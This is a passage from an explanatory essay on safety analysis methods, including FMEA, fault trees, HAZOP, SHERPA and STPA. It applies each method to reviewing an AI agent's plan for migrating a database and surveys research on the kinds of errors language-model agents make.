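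Teams usually settle such differences by discussion. In the surface guided radiation therapy study, two physicists scored the failure modes independently, and the team then agreed on a single set of scores without formally recording the original differences. Those differences could be the most useful part for someone reviewing a plan. If a developer gives the row count a 2 for detection and a database administrator gives it a 9, the company should find out what the administrator knows before it settles on a 5. It also shouldn't approve plans automatically when every RPN is below some limit, since another reviewer could easily score the same plan above it.

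### Failures in combination

Each row of an FMEA describes one failure, with everything else assumed to work. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British guide to reliability engineering, therefore lists the method's restriction to single point failures as a limitation.

If the backup in step 1 is corrupt but the copy is good, nobody needs the backup, so the end effect is minor. If the copy is incomplete but the backup is good, the company can restore the missing records, so the end effect is a few hours of disruption. Both rows could reasonably get a low severity score. But if both failures happen and the agent then wipes the old server, the missing records are permanently lost, and no row describes that outcome.

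Analysts could add rows for combinations of failures, but the number of rows grows quickly. If each of the plan's five steps has four failure modes, there are 20 single failures, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At five minutes each, the single failures take less than two hours, the pairs almost 16 hours and the triples 95 hours. Analysts could drop the 30 pairs in which both failures belong to the same step, since in many of them the two failures can't occur together, but that still leaves 160 pairs.

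Analysts can avoid most of this work by using a fault tree, which starts from one outcome, the "top event", and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one is enough. In Teikari's example, a tank has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water, and each pump can fail in four ways. The water supply fails only if both pumps fail, so the tree yields 16 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event, each with one failure from each pump. Analysts never have to consider combinations that leave the water running, such as two failures of the same pump.

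Analysts usually calculate the probability of a cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its events, which assumes the events are independent. If each of the eight pump failures has a probability of 1%, the chance of losing both pumps is about 0.16%. But the pumps may share a power supply, or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both. Common-cause analysis is the search for such shared dependencies. When engineers can't identify them all, they may assume a fixed fraction of one part's failures will also disable its backup. If that fraction is 10%, the chance of losing both pumps to shared causes alone is about 0.4%, which is higher than the original estimate.

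In the database plan, the top event could be the permanent loss of customer records. This requires an incomplete copy that nobody notices, an unusable backup and the loss of the original. Step 5 wipes the original even if everything goes to plan. Teikari lists a symbol for events that are not failures, so a fault tree can include this step. Suppose the unnoticed bad copy has a probability of 5% and the unusable backup 1%. If these are independent, the chance of permanent loss is 0.05%. But step 5 also destroys the backup, as the administrator saw in the premortem, so the chance is 5%, a hundred times higher.

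Each loss needs its own fault tree, and someone has to think of the loss before anyone can draw the tree. Probabilities are hard to obtain for a plan that will run once, and Teikari notes that analysts have to leave out the quantitative steps when they apply fault trees to software. They can still find the combinations of failures without numbers, but the tree will show the shared disk only if someone has checked where the backup goes.

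## Deviation from intent: HAZOP

A HAZOP team starts from what is supposed to happen and looks for ways something else could happen, whereas an FMEA starts from parts or steps. The team uses a short list of prompts to think of possibilities they might otherwise miss.

### Intent, nodes and guide words

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes an international standard for the method, IEC 61882. The second edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), defines the design intent as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies so that an item meets its requirements. For a pipe, the intent might be to carry 100 litres of a chemical a minute from a tank to a reactor.

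The team divides the system into parts small enough for each to have a clear intent. Process engineers usually call these parts nodes. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, gives lines and vessels as examples. Each node has properties called parameters, such as flow, temperature and pressure.

A guide word is a word or short phrase for one type of departure from the intent. Combining it with a parameter produces a deviation, so "more" and "temperature" give "too hot". IEC lists seven basic guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". "As well as" means something extra happens, such as water entering the reactor along with the chemical. "Part of" means only some of the intent happens, as when a mixture arrives without one of its ingredients. "Other than" means something else happens instead, as when someone fills the tank with the wrong chemical.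 IEC also suggests words for timing and order, which matter most in procedures.

The guide words aren't specific to chemistry or to any particular plant, so they also work elsewhere. In the database example, the old server could be a node, and the programs that read the database could be a parameter. The intent, as far as the agent knows, is that the customer application reads the database. The guide word "as well as" then gives the deviation "another program reads it too". The team can identify this possibility without anyone having heard of the billing job, but only if it has chosen "programs that read the database" as a parameter. The IEC acknowledges that this choice is partly subjective.

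### One node: the feed to a reactor

Suppose a plant makes a product by pumping chemical B into a stirred reactor that already holds chemical A. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. The node is the line from the tank of B to the reactor. It has a filter, a pump, a flow meter and a control valve, and a controller adjusts the valve according to the meter. The intent is to deliver 100 litres a minute. Four guide words applied to flow might give these rows:

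| Guide word | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | The tank is empty; a power cut stops the pump | The reaction stops and the company loses the batch | Low-flow alarm | Add a low-level alarm to the tank |
| More | Too much flow | The valve sticks open; the meter reads too low, so the controller opens the valve further | The reactor heats up faster than the water can cool it, and may burst | High-flow alarm; pressure relief valve | Shut off the feed automatically if the reactor gets too hot |
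| Less | Too little flow | Dirt blocks the filter; the pipe leaks | The batch takes longer; B may spill | Low-flow alarm | Find out whether the alarm would detect a leak beyond the meter |
| Reverse | Flow from the reactor to the tank | The pump stops while the reactor is at a higher pressure than the tank | A reacts with B in the tank, which has no cooling | One-way valve | Add a valve that closes when the pump stops |

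Listing causes next to safeguards helps the team see which safeguards work against which causes. The high-flow alarm uses the flow meter, so it would sound if the valve stuck open. But if the meter read too low, the controller would increase the flow and the alarm would stay silent, so the action relies on the reactor's temperature instead.

Under the IEC's procedure, the team records any recommendations it makes in the meeting, but leaves the solutions mainly to the people responsible for the design.

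### Deviations and failure modes

Some deviations look just like failure modes. "No flow", for example, is close to "the pump delivers nothing". But an analyst doing an FMEA starts with the pump and asks how it could fail, whereas a HAZOP team starts with the flow and asks what could stop it. The team may therefore find causes outside the equipment, such as a late delivery of B or an operator who closed the wrong valve.

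An FMEA could miss reverse flow. The row for a stopped pump would probably list "no flow" as the local effect, and the analyst might then move on to the next part. Whether the flow reverses depends on the pressures at the two ends of the line, which are not properties of the pump.

Starting from the deviation can also reveal causes that several parts share. A power cut that stops the feed pump may also stop the stirrer and the cooling-water pump, leaving a hot reactor with no cooling. An FMEA would put these failures in separate rows. A HAZOP lists "power cut" as a cause of no feed and again as a cause of no cooling water, which makes the team more likely to connect the two. The team may still miss the connection, because it examines one deviation at a time.

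### The team and the hours

IEC calls for a trained and experienced leader and specialists from several disciplines, preferably with a recorder to take the minutes. For the reactor, a team of six could include the leader, the recorder, the engineer who designed the feed line, an operator, an instrument engineer and someone from maintenance.

The number of combinations is the number of nodes times the number of parameters times the number of guide words. A plant with 40 nodes, five parameters per node and seven guide words has 1,400. Many of these are meaningless ("reverse temperature", for example), so the leader usually selects the useful ones beforehand. If 12 of the 35 combinations at each node remain, the team has 480 deviations to discuss. At ten minutes each, this takes 80 hours of meetings, or 60 eight-hour person-days for the team of six. Half-day sessions help because the work is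 tiring, and at one session per working day the meetings would take four weeks.

Larger nodes reduce the total, and IEC accepts them for simple or low-risk systems, but a node with several functions has no single clear intent to deviate from.

One person working from diagrams can go much faster. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation that software engineers use to describe how a system should behave. One of the robots it analyzes helps elderly patients stand up. That task has nine conditions, such as the robot being in front of the patient, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations.

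Guiochet reports totals for three robot projects. In one, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations across two types of diagram, made recommendations for only 86, and identified 28 hazards. In another, 1,694 deviations led to 394 recommendations but only 21 hazards. The number of deviations is therefore a poor guide to the number of hazards, partly because different guide words often lead to the same hazard. Each study took less than half a person-month, or at most about two minutes per deviation for the largest project.

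These studies were quick partly because robotics experts and, for the patient robot, doctors had helped to draw or check the diagrams. They also checked the resulting hazards and recommendations. The method still depends on the experts' knowledge, although they don't have to be present while every deviation is examined.

### What the method requires

The team needs a design intent that is stated and correct. Suppose the designer specified 100 litres a minute but the cooling system can handle only 80. A line that delivers 100 shows no deviation, and the reactor overheats. IEC treats verifying the intent as outside the HAZOP, although the leader should make sure the intent is accurate before the study begins. The agent's plan has the same problem, because wiping the old server is part of the intent and so isn't a deviation.

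IEC also notes that most written intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, so the team should add foreseeable abnormal conditions, such as extreme weather or interference by outsiders. A reviewer has even more to add when the plan is only five short lines.

Sometimes a team discovers during the study that the intent needs changing. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. It used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". The robot was originally required to respond to the radiographer's commands within a second, but a robot that did so could have moved before the patient was ready. After the analysis, the robot had to wait until the patient was ready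 and in a valid posture, and the one-second limit applied only from then on.

The study also needs a fixed boundary. Guiochet warns that results become questionable when the boundary is vague or too wide. The reactor team may never discuss a power cut if it leaves the plant's electricity supply out of the study, but trying to cover every system that shares the supply could keep the team from ever finishing.

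Finally, HAZOP needs a settled design and a team that knows it. NSW Department of Planning's *HIPAP 8* (2011), an Australian government guideline, places HAZOP at the detail design stage. If the study is held earlier, the team may spend its meetings designing the plant, and its findings may rest on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Stefanakos and colleagues point out that an analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs significantly from the design. An AI agent's plan is already complete when the reviewer receives it, but the executor can still depart from it.

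### Criticism from practitioners

According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guide, ICI developed the method after concluding that the quality of its existing reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team. HAZOP has reduced this problem but not removed it. Guiochet still considers the analysts' ability and teamwork decisive.

Paul Baybutt, a process safety specialist, published a critique of HAZOP in the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. According to Primatech's summary, HAZOP's weaknesses include the difficulty of identifying parameters and important deviations, the limits of the guide words, and a lack of guidance on finding causes. The summary also lists multiple deviations and how deviations spread through a plant.

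The reactor shows why these weaknesses matter. Reverse flow is dangerous only if the pump stops and the one-way valve also leaks, but a team that considers one deviation at a time may list the valve as a safeguard without considering both failures together. "More temperature" in the reactor can result from "less flow" in the cooling system, a different node that the team may have examined two weeks earlier.

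Baybutt also criticizes HAZOP for making it hard to focus on one type of hazard. If the company's main worry is a runaway reaction, its causes will be scattered across dozens of rows about flow, temperature and composition. A fault tree for the explosion would collect them in one place.

Baybutt criticized HAZOP without concluding that companies should abandon it. Primatech's list of his papers includes 2016 guidelines for addressing the method's limitations, and its summary of his critique suggests that teams can partly compensate for weaknesses they know about. IEC's procedure allows for this, since teams may add guide words before the examination starts, apply them to matters such as access and the working environment, and carry out a more detailed FMEA where necessary. Guiochet replies that no single technique can find every hazard.

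These answers are reasonable, but most of them make the quality of the study depend again on who leads it, because the leader has to choose the extra words and notice when two rows belong together.

### Guide words for learned components

HAZOP becomes harder to apply when part of the system is a machine learning model, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody has specified it in full. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, made an early attempt to deal with this. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection model to find its dock. They divide the analysis into three levels:

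1. **The whole system.** The nodes are functions such as sending data from the camera. If no data arrives, the vehicle takes no action and the current may push it off course. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.
2. **The model's development.** The nodes are stages such as collecting and labelling data. "Less" now refers to the amount of data instead of the volume of a liquid, and a "wrong label" can lead to inaccurate predictions.
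3. **The inside of the model.** The nodes are layers or groups of layers, and a deviation might be that one of them extracts the wrong features from an image.

The second level is the most useful addition. A labelling mistake can happen months before the vehicle enters the water, so a team that studied only the running vehicle might see the misclassification without finding its cause. Qi and colleagues also add guide words, including "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last of which covers tampering by an attacker.

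The third level is less convincing. Analysts can identify a deviation only if they know the intent, and engineers rarely specify what a particular group of layers should produce. "Wrong" is also a weak prompt, because it gives the analyst no hint of what might be wrong. Qi and colleagues link hazards on different levels partly by matching guide words, but they acknowledge that two experts may use different words for the same cause. They illustrate the method on one vehicle and do not measure whether it finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP.

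Later work has mostly changed HAZOP's guide words. Molloy (2022) chose guide words for the perception systems of autonomous machines, considering the surroundings as well as the learned model, and tried them in a partial analysis of a road vehicle. In a 2025 presentation, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed adding "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", though it said the presentation did not necessarily reflect its policy.

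Adding guide words creates more combinations to check, and some reveal no new hazards. Stefanakos and colleagues found that "early" and "late" did not identify separate hazards for purely logical decisions, because a decision made too soon or too late showed up as a wrong or missing decision. They recorded these cases as not applicable.

Some of HSE's words also suit an agent's plan better than others. "Drift" describes a model whose performance worsens as conditions change over months, which hardly applies to a database move that takes an afternoon. "Misinterpretation" fits the third step well, since the agent could wrongly attribute a real gap between the row counts to new orders.

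## Errors in a sequence of actions: procedural HAZOP and human-error taxonomies

A procedure has a different intent at each step, unlike the reactor feed line, whose intent all day was to deliver 100 litres a minute. Later steps also often rely on earlier ones. HAZOP teams therefore treat each step of a procedure as a node and use guide words for the ways someone could carry it out wrongly.

### Steps as nodes

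Suppose an operator starts up the reactor by filling it with A, turning on the cooling water, starting the stirrer and opening the feed valve for B. Eight guide words might give these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The operator never turns on the cooling water |
| Partly done | The operator opens the cooling valve only halfway |
| Too early | The operator opens the feed valve before the cooling water reaches full flow |
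| Too late | The operator opens the feed valve after A has become too cold to react, so B builds up |
| Out of order | The operator feeds in B before starting the stirrer, and the two chemicals then mix all at once |
| Repeated | The operator fills the reactor with A twice, and it overflows |
| Wrong object | The operator opens the feed valve of the reactor next door |
| Something extra | The operator also opens the drain valve |

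Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, argue that most companies neglect this kind of study. They compiled 47 major accidents and found that 66% happened during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work, although a continuous plant typically spends 5% of the year or less in these phases. They estimate that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during an hour of such work than during an hour of normal operation. They are consultants who sell these studies, and they chose the accidents, but a difference this large would remain even if the selection were considerably biased.

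Bridges and Clark give the example of BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. The site had done a HAZOP of the equipment in continuous operation. The HAZOP team decided that a switch warning of a very high liquid level in a column wasn't critical, because instruments in neighbouring units would also reveal the problem. But during start-up, operators routinely filled the column above the switch and expected readings in the neighbouring units to swing. Bridges and Clark think a study of the start-up procedure would probably have identified the switch as critical. They have the benefit of hindsight, but the example shows that a safeguard that works in one phase of operation may not work in another.

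A shorter form of procedural HAZOP has only two guide words, one for skipping a step and one for doing it wrong. For a procedure of 30 steps, the short form gives 60 combinations and the full list above gives 240. However, a team using the short form has to think of errors in timing, order and choice of object for itself under the heading of "wrong". Bridges and Clark describe an operator who opens a steam valve before a feed valve. Both actions may be safe for the operator's hands, but in that order they could overheat the reactor. A team using two guide words may miss this if each valve opens correctly.

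### What counts as an error

The short form resembles the distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. An error of omission is leaving out a step or a whole task. An error of commission is doing something incorrectly, such as choosing the wrong control, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or doing too much or too little.

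In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason classified errors by how they relate to what the person intended. Slips and lapses occur when the intention is right but the execution goes wrong. An administrator who means to wipe the old server but types the new one's name has made a slip, and one who forgets to count the rows has had a lapse. A mistake is a faulty intention, which the person may carry out perfectly, such as relying on row counts to prove that a copy is good. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, such as skipping the count to finish before the weekend. A plan may already contain mistakes when a reviewer reads it, but the reviewer can only anticipate slips and lapses in carrying it out.

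Erik Hollnagel distinguished the observable form of an error, which he called its phenotype, from its cause, which he called its genotype. A step done late, for example, could be caused by a distraction, an ambiguous instruction or a slow tool. Guide words describe the observable form, so a team can list deviations before it knows what would cause them.

Analysts can choose guide words more selectively if they first classify the step. SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, came from work on nuclear and petrochemical plants in the 1980s. Its users break a task into small steps and assign each step to one of five types. Each type has its own list of errors, 24 in all:

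| Type of step | Errors to consider | Example from the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Ten, including bad timing, wrong direction, wrong object and omission | The agent copies the empty new database over the old one |
| Checking | Six, including an incomplete check and a check of the wrong object | The agent counts the rows on the old server twice |
| Retrieval | No information, wrong information or incomplete information | The agent reads an out-of-date list of servers |
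| Communication | The same three errors in passing information on | The agent reports that the copy finished but not that the counts differed |
| Selection | No choice or the wrong choice | The agent picks last month's backup |

For each credible error, the analyst notes the consequences and the later step at which someone could recover from it, and rates its likelihood and criticality as low, medium or high. In the database plan, the agent can still recover from a bad copy at step 3. After step 5, the entry for recovery would be "none".

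### How well people predict errors

Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, compared predicted errors with errors that pilots reported. Eight engineering graduates with no background in aviation learned SHERPA and predicted the errors pilots could make during an automatic landing in one type of airliner. They predicted the errors again four weeks later. Separately, 46 pilots who flew the aircraft reported which errors they had made or knew a colleague had made.

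The pilots reported 57 kinds of error. The most common was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob, which 78% of them admitted to. This mistake had been predicted using SHERPA's "wrong object" error type. Almost 20% of the pilots had forgotten the landing gear until someone reminded them.

When Harris and colleagues pooled the eight analysts' predictions, they included 52 of the 57 errors, a hit rate of 91%. Only four of the pooled predictions were false alarms, meaning errors that no pilot had reported. Individual analysts did much worse on average, with mean hit rates of 55% on the first attempt and 65% on the second, and a range of 29% to 94%. Nearly half of their predictions were false alarms. The analyst with the 94% hit rate also produced the most false alarms, 116.

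Harris and colleagues must have counted errors differently in the pooled and individual analyses, because combining eight lists cannot remove false alarms and the pooled list should have had at least 116. The figure of four is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a team would raise. The hit rates may also be too high, because the researchers based much of the pilots' questionnaire on the same breakdown of the task that they gave the analysts. On the other hand, some false alarms may be errors that pilots had made without noticing.

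Other studies suggest that prediction works reasonably well. Baber and Stanton (1996) used two methods, one of them SHERPA under another name, to predict errors in using a ticket machine. The predictions compared favourably with the errors people made at a real machine, and making them took far less time than observing users. *Error analysis of ticket vending machines* predicted errors at three machines in London stations from a brief inspection, then compared them with observations from two periods five years apart. Its error categories accounted for most of the differences between the machines, but some observed errors remained unexplained.

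An error list written for one setting may work better than a general one. *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET* reports that HET, a template written for flight decks, outperformed SHERPA and a human-error version of HAZOP. This result is a reason to ask whether AI agents need their own list.

### Messages between a person and a robot

Analysts can also use HAZOP-UML, the method Guiochet used on the robot that helps patients stand up, to examine the order of events. They draw a sequence diagram, which lists the messages between the person and the robot from top to bottom in the order they should occur. A message can be a spoken command, a signal or a physical act, such as a patient pulling on the robot's handles.

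The analyst applies guide words to five properties of each message: its place in the order, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition attached to it, and the values it carries. For the order, "no" means nobody sends the message, "more than" means someone sends it too often, and "reverse" means two messages swap places. For the receiver, "other than" means the message goes to the wrong receiver.

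In one project, a mobile robot with an arm worked alongside people in a factory. The analyst considered about 1,400 deviations of 91 messages and could give a meaning to 589 of them. About a quarter of those 589 came from "before", "after", "reverse", "early" and "late". Guide words about how often messages are sent produced far fewer. "More than" gave seven, and the analyst didn't use "less than" at all, because the diagrams didn't specify how often anything should happen. A terse plan limits a review in the same way, because reviewers can only apply a guide word to something the plan describes.

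Guiochet also compared HAZOP-UML with a preliminary hazard analysis of the patient robot, which a safety analyst and robotics experts had done in a workshop. The HAZOP-UML analysis covered every hazard from the workshop and several more, including the possibility that the robot would get in the way of medical staff in an emergency. The message analysis added hazards that the analysis of conditions had missed, such as injuries from a sudden movement while the robot was carrying a patient on its seat. The comparison can't reveal hazards that both studies missed. Guiochet also acknowledges that the diagrams and tables don't explicitly include the surroundings, so a change in lighting, for example, could alter a deviation and its consequences without appearing in the analysis.

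### Steps 2 to 5 of the database plan

Eight guide words applied to the last four steps of the database plan give 32 combinations. These are some of the more useful ones:

| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Copy | Too early | The agent copies the database before customers have stopped writing to it | Later orders exist only on the old server | Stop customers from writing before the copy starts |
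| 2. Copy | Repeated | The agent copies again after redirecting the application | Old records overwrite new ones | Block further copies after step 4 |
| 3. Row count | Wrong object | The agent counts the old database twice | The counts match whatever the copy contains | Record the server's name with each count |
| 4. Redirect | Partly done | The website uses the new server, but the mobile app still uses the old one | Orders end up in two places | Check the old server for new data |
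| 4. Redirect | Out of order | The agent redirects the application before copying the data | Customers can't see their earlier orders | Make step 4 depend on steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. Wipe | Something extra | The agent wipes the backup along with the database | The company has nothing to restore from | Keep the backup on another machine |

The first row describes a hazard that can arise even when every step works. Suppose the copying tool finishes at 2:00 and has copied everything customers wrote up to then. The agent immediately confirms that the row counts match, then redirects the application at 2:20. If customers place one order a minute, 20 orders reach only the old server, and step 5 deletes them. A backup on another machine wouldn't help, because the agent made it before those orders existed.

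An FMEA of the copy could include missed changes as a failure mode, but here the copy misses nothing, the row count is correct, and the redirect works. The loss comes from the 20 minutes between the copy and the redirect, which no step in the plan covers.

Considering "out of order" leads the reviewer to the same interval. If the agent redirected the application first, new orders would go straight to the new server instead of being stranded on the old one, but customers would temporarily be unable to see their earlier orders. The reviewer can see from comparing the two sequences that the danger depends on where customers' data goes between steps. The company can remove that danger by blocking customer writes before step 2 and allowing them again after step 4. The premortem led to much the same remedy, but only because a developer happened to think of the problem.

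The guide word works here only if the reviewer interprets "too early" broadly. In the IEC's list, as Guiochet adapts it, "early" means earlier than expected by the clock. The agent copies the database when the plan says to, so the copy isn't early by that definition. For a condition that a robot has to check, Guiochet defines "early" as earlier than synchronization with the environment requires. Under that definition, the reviewer has to ask what must happen before the copy, which is that customers stop writing to the database. Bridges and Clark say these studies are meant to find out what happens when people don't follow a procedure, not to check that the procedure is right. A reviewer who kept strictly to that purpose could complete all 32 combinations and still approve the plan.

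The billing job is harder to find. Applying "too early" to step 5 might lead a reviewer to ask whether anything still needs the old server, but they would have to look elsewhere for the answer.

### From human errors to agent errors

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sorted the failures of language-model agents into ten categories, based on records of failed runs and earlier classifications. Several closely resemble the human errors:

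| Human error | Closest agent failure | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Step omitted | Premature termination: the agent stops before the task is complete | Good, though people also skip steps in the middle |
| Step repeated | Step loop: the agent repeats earlier steps for no reason | Good |
| Wrong object | Invocation issue: the agent uses a tool incorrectly | Partial, since the category covers other misuse too |
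| Something extra | Termination miss: the agent continues after finishing the task | Partial, since extra actions can also come earlier |
| Lapse of memory | Context miss: the agent overlooks relevant information from earlier | Good in form, but the cause differs |
| Violation | Instruction unfollowing: the agent departs from its instructions | Uncertain, since a log rarely establishes intent |
| Step out of order | No separate category | Other classifications include it |
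| Error from fatigue | None | Poor |

Errors of order do appear elsewhere. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write complete plans before acting, much like the agent in the database example. Its category of logic errors includes bad ordering and missing prerequisites, such as copying a database without first stopping the writes. Logic errors occurred in 6% of GPT-5's plans and 45% of the worst model's. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

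*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) reports that incorrect sequences of tool calls were the dominant failure in four representative models. The models were too quick to use tools that change things and often ignored the required order of steps. This classification calls for some caution because a language model did it. Bi and colleagues found that even the best model they tested correctly attributed only 18% of failures without their diagnostic framework.

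Agents also do things that nobody asked for. In *WorldBench* (2026), the category "collateral edit" accounted for a substantial share of failures in every agent tested. Repetition made up 10.4% of failures in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026).

Hollnagel's distinction helps explain why the lists overlap so much. An omitted step looks the same whether a person or an agent omits it, but the causes can have little in common. Bridges and Clark warn that fatigue after two weeks of long hours can make errors 10 or 20 times more frequent. An agent doesn't get tired, but it can lose information during a long task because of context overflow, which *UniACE* (2026) defines as a history that exceeds the model's limit and gets cut short. The result may look like a tired operator forgetting an instruction, but a rest break wouldn't help the agent, whereas repeating the instruction might.

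The human lists have bigger gaps where an agent has to interpret information. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people read 170 failed runs and label the first failure each agent did not recover from. In 52 runs (31%), the agent had misinterpreted a tool's output. SHERPA's retrieval errors cover getting the wrong information, but not drawing the wrong conclusion from the right information, which Reason would call a mistake. A reviewer can guard against this in step 3 by writing into the plan which row count allows the agent to continue.

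In another 17 runs (10%), the failure was what Barke and colleagues call "invention of new information", which covers making up facts as well as altering or leaving out real ones. The shares depend on which runs they chose, and 39 of the runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Invention also appears in other work. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, 32% of the agents' attempts to go directly to a web address led to invalid links. *AgentHallu* (2026) includes the introduction of nonexistent facts among the hallucinations that occur during planning, and Sun and colleagues found unsupported or invented information in 3% to 33% of complete plans, depending on the model.

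The lists of human errors have no guide word for a step based on something the planner made up, although people also act on false beliefs. Suppose the agent's first step saves the backup to a folder it assumes is on a separate backup disk. If no such disk is connected, the command may create the folder on the old server and finish without an error. The agent hasn't omitted, delayed or repeated a step, so the guide words for those errors don't apply.

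A reviewer could add "unfounded" to the guide words and ask where the agent learned about each thing a step relies on. For the folder, the agent would have to show that a separate disk is connected. For step 5, it would have to show that nothing else uses the old database, and a list of the programs connected on a single day can't show that.

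## Unsafe control: system-theoretic process analysis

A HAZOP team has little reason to question step 5 of the database plan, because wiping the old server is the intended action. An analyst using STPA treats the wipe as a command and looks for situations in which giving it would be dangerous, even if the executor follows the plan exactly.

### Accidents as a control problem

STPA is based on Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. In this theory, a controller is a person, program or organization that gives commands in pursuit of a goal. Controllers have to keep the system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A faulty part can break these constraints, and so can poorly controlled interactions, as with the rental cars on the ferries.

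Leveson and Thomas contrast this with the older practice of dividing a system into parts, analysing each one and combining the results. The older practice works only if parts behave the same together as they do separately. In the database plan, the backup and the wipe each work on their own, but together they leave the company with nothing to restore.

In an example from the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator often broke, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software didn't reproduce this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to improve the software, but an engineer who looked only at the pedals might have fitted stronger ones.

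Leveson and Thomas define control broadly, to include regulation, workplace culture and even self-interest. By that definition almost any accident is a control problem, which makes the theory hard to refute. A better test is whether the procedure based on the theory helps people find hazards.

### How a false belief produces a harmful command

A controller sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) quotes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it.

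In STPA, the process model is the controller's representation of the state of the process. For a person this is a mental picture, and for software it may be just a stored value, such as "landed: yes". The controller also has a rule for choosing commands, which Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm. A controller with a sound rule can still give a harmful command if its process model is wrong.

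They describe how this happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed, to avoid damaging the spacecraft. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The engineers knew this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) traces the accident around the control loop, from false feedback to a false belief, an unsafe command and the crash.

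Control can also become unsafe when one controller acts on a false assumption about what another has done. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches that detect weight on the wheels from activating, so the thrust reversers didn't deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

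Leveson and Thomas list four ways a process model can become wrong. The controller may receive incorrect feedback, receive it late or not at all, or misinterpret correct feedback. The design may also fail to provide the relevant feedback.

### Steps 1 and 2: what to prevent, and who controls what

An STPA has four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying loss scenarios. For the database plan, the company might start with two losses, permanent loss of customer data (L-1) and loss of income (L-2). The analyst then links each hazard to a loss:

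- **H-1:** Some customer records have no usable copy [L-1].
- **H-2:** A program the company relies on can't read the data it needs [L-2].

H-1 is a hazard rather than a loss because the company might still reconstruct the records, for example from its payment provider's data. H-2 could last for weeks before causing a loss, since the billing job reads the data only once a month. Inverting the hazards gives the system's constraints. Every customer record must have a usable copy, and every program the company relies on must be able to read its data.

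The control structure shows who can give commands to whom and what feedback they receive. Analysts usually draw it as a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Planner and executor | Approve, reject or return the plan | The written plan |
| Planner | Executor | The five steps | What it learned about the servers before writing the plan |
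| Executor | Both servers | Back up, copy, count, redirect, wipe | Success and error messages; row counts |
| Customer application | The server it is connected to | Read and write records | Confirmation of each write |

The table already shows two problems. The reviewer receives no feedback after approving the plan and has no command to stop the executor. The executor and the customer application both act on the old server but don't communicate, so the executor gets no signal when a customer places an order during the copy.

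The planner and the executor are the same agent in this example, but listing them separately shows that the executor starts with whatever the planner believed about the servers.

### Step 3: when wiping the server is unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

1. The controller doesn't give a command that is needed.
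2. The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops a continuous command too soon or applies it for too long.

The second type includes commands with the wrong amount or direction, such as braking too gently. Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, but an analyst can consider all four and still overlook the context that makes a command dangerous.

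Analysts write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. One example is "The executor (controller) gives (type) the wipe command (command) while the old server holds the only usable copy of some records (context) [H-1]." The context is essential because engineers wouldn't include a command that was always unsafe.

Applying all four types to the wipe command gives these results:

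| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The executor doesn't wipe the old server before the company sells it | H-3 |
| Given | The executor wipes the old server while it holds the only usable copy of some records | H-1 |
| Given | The executor wipes the old server while another program still depends on it | H-2 |
| Too early | The executor wipes the old server before the latest orders have reached the new one | H-1 |
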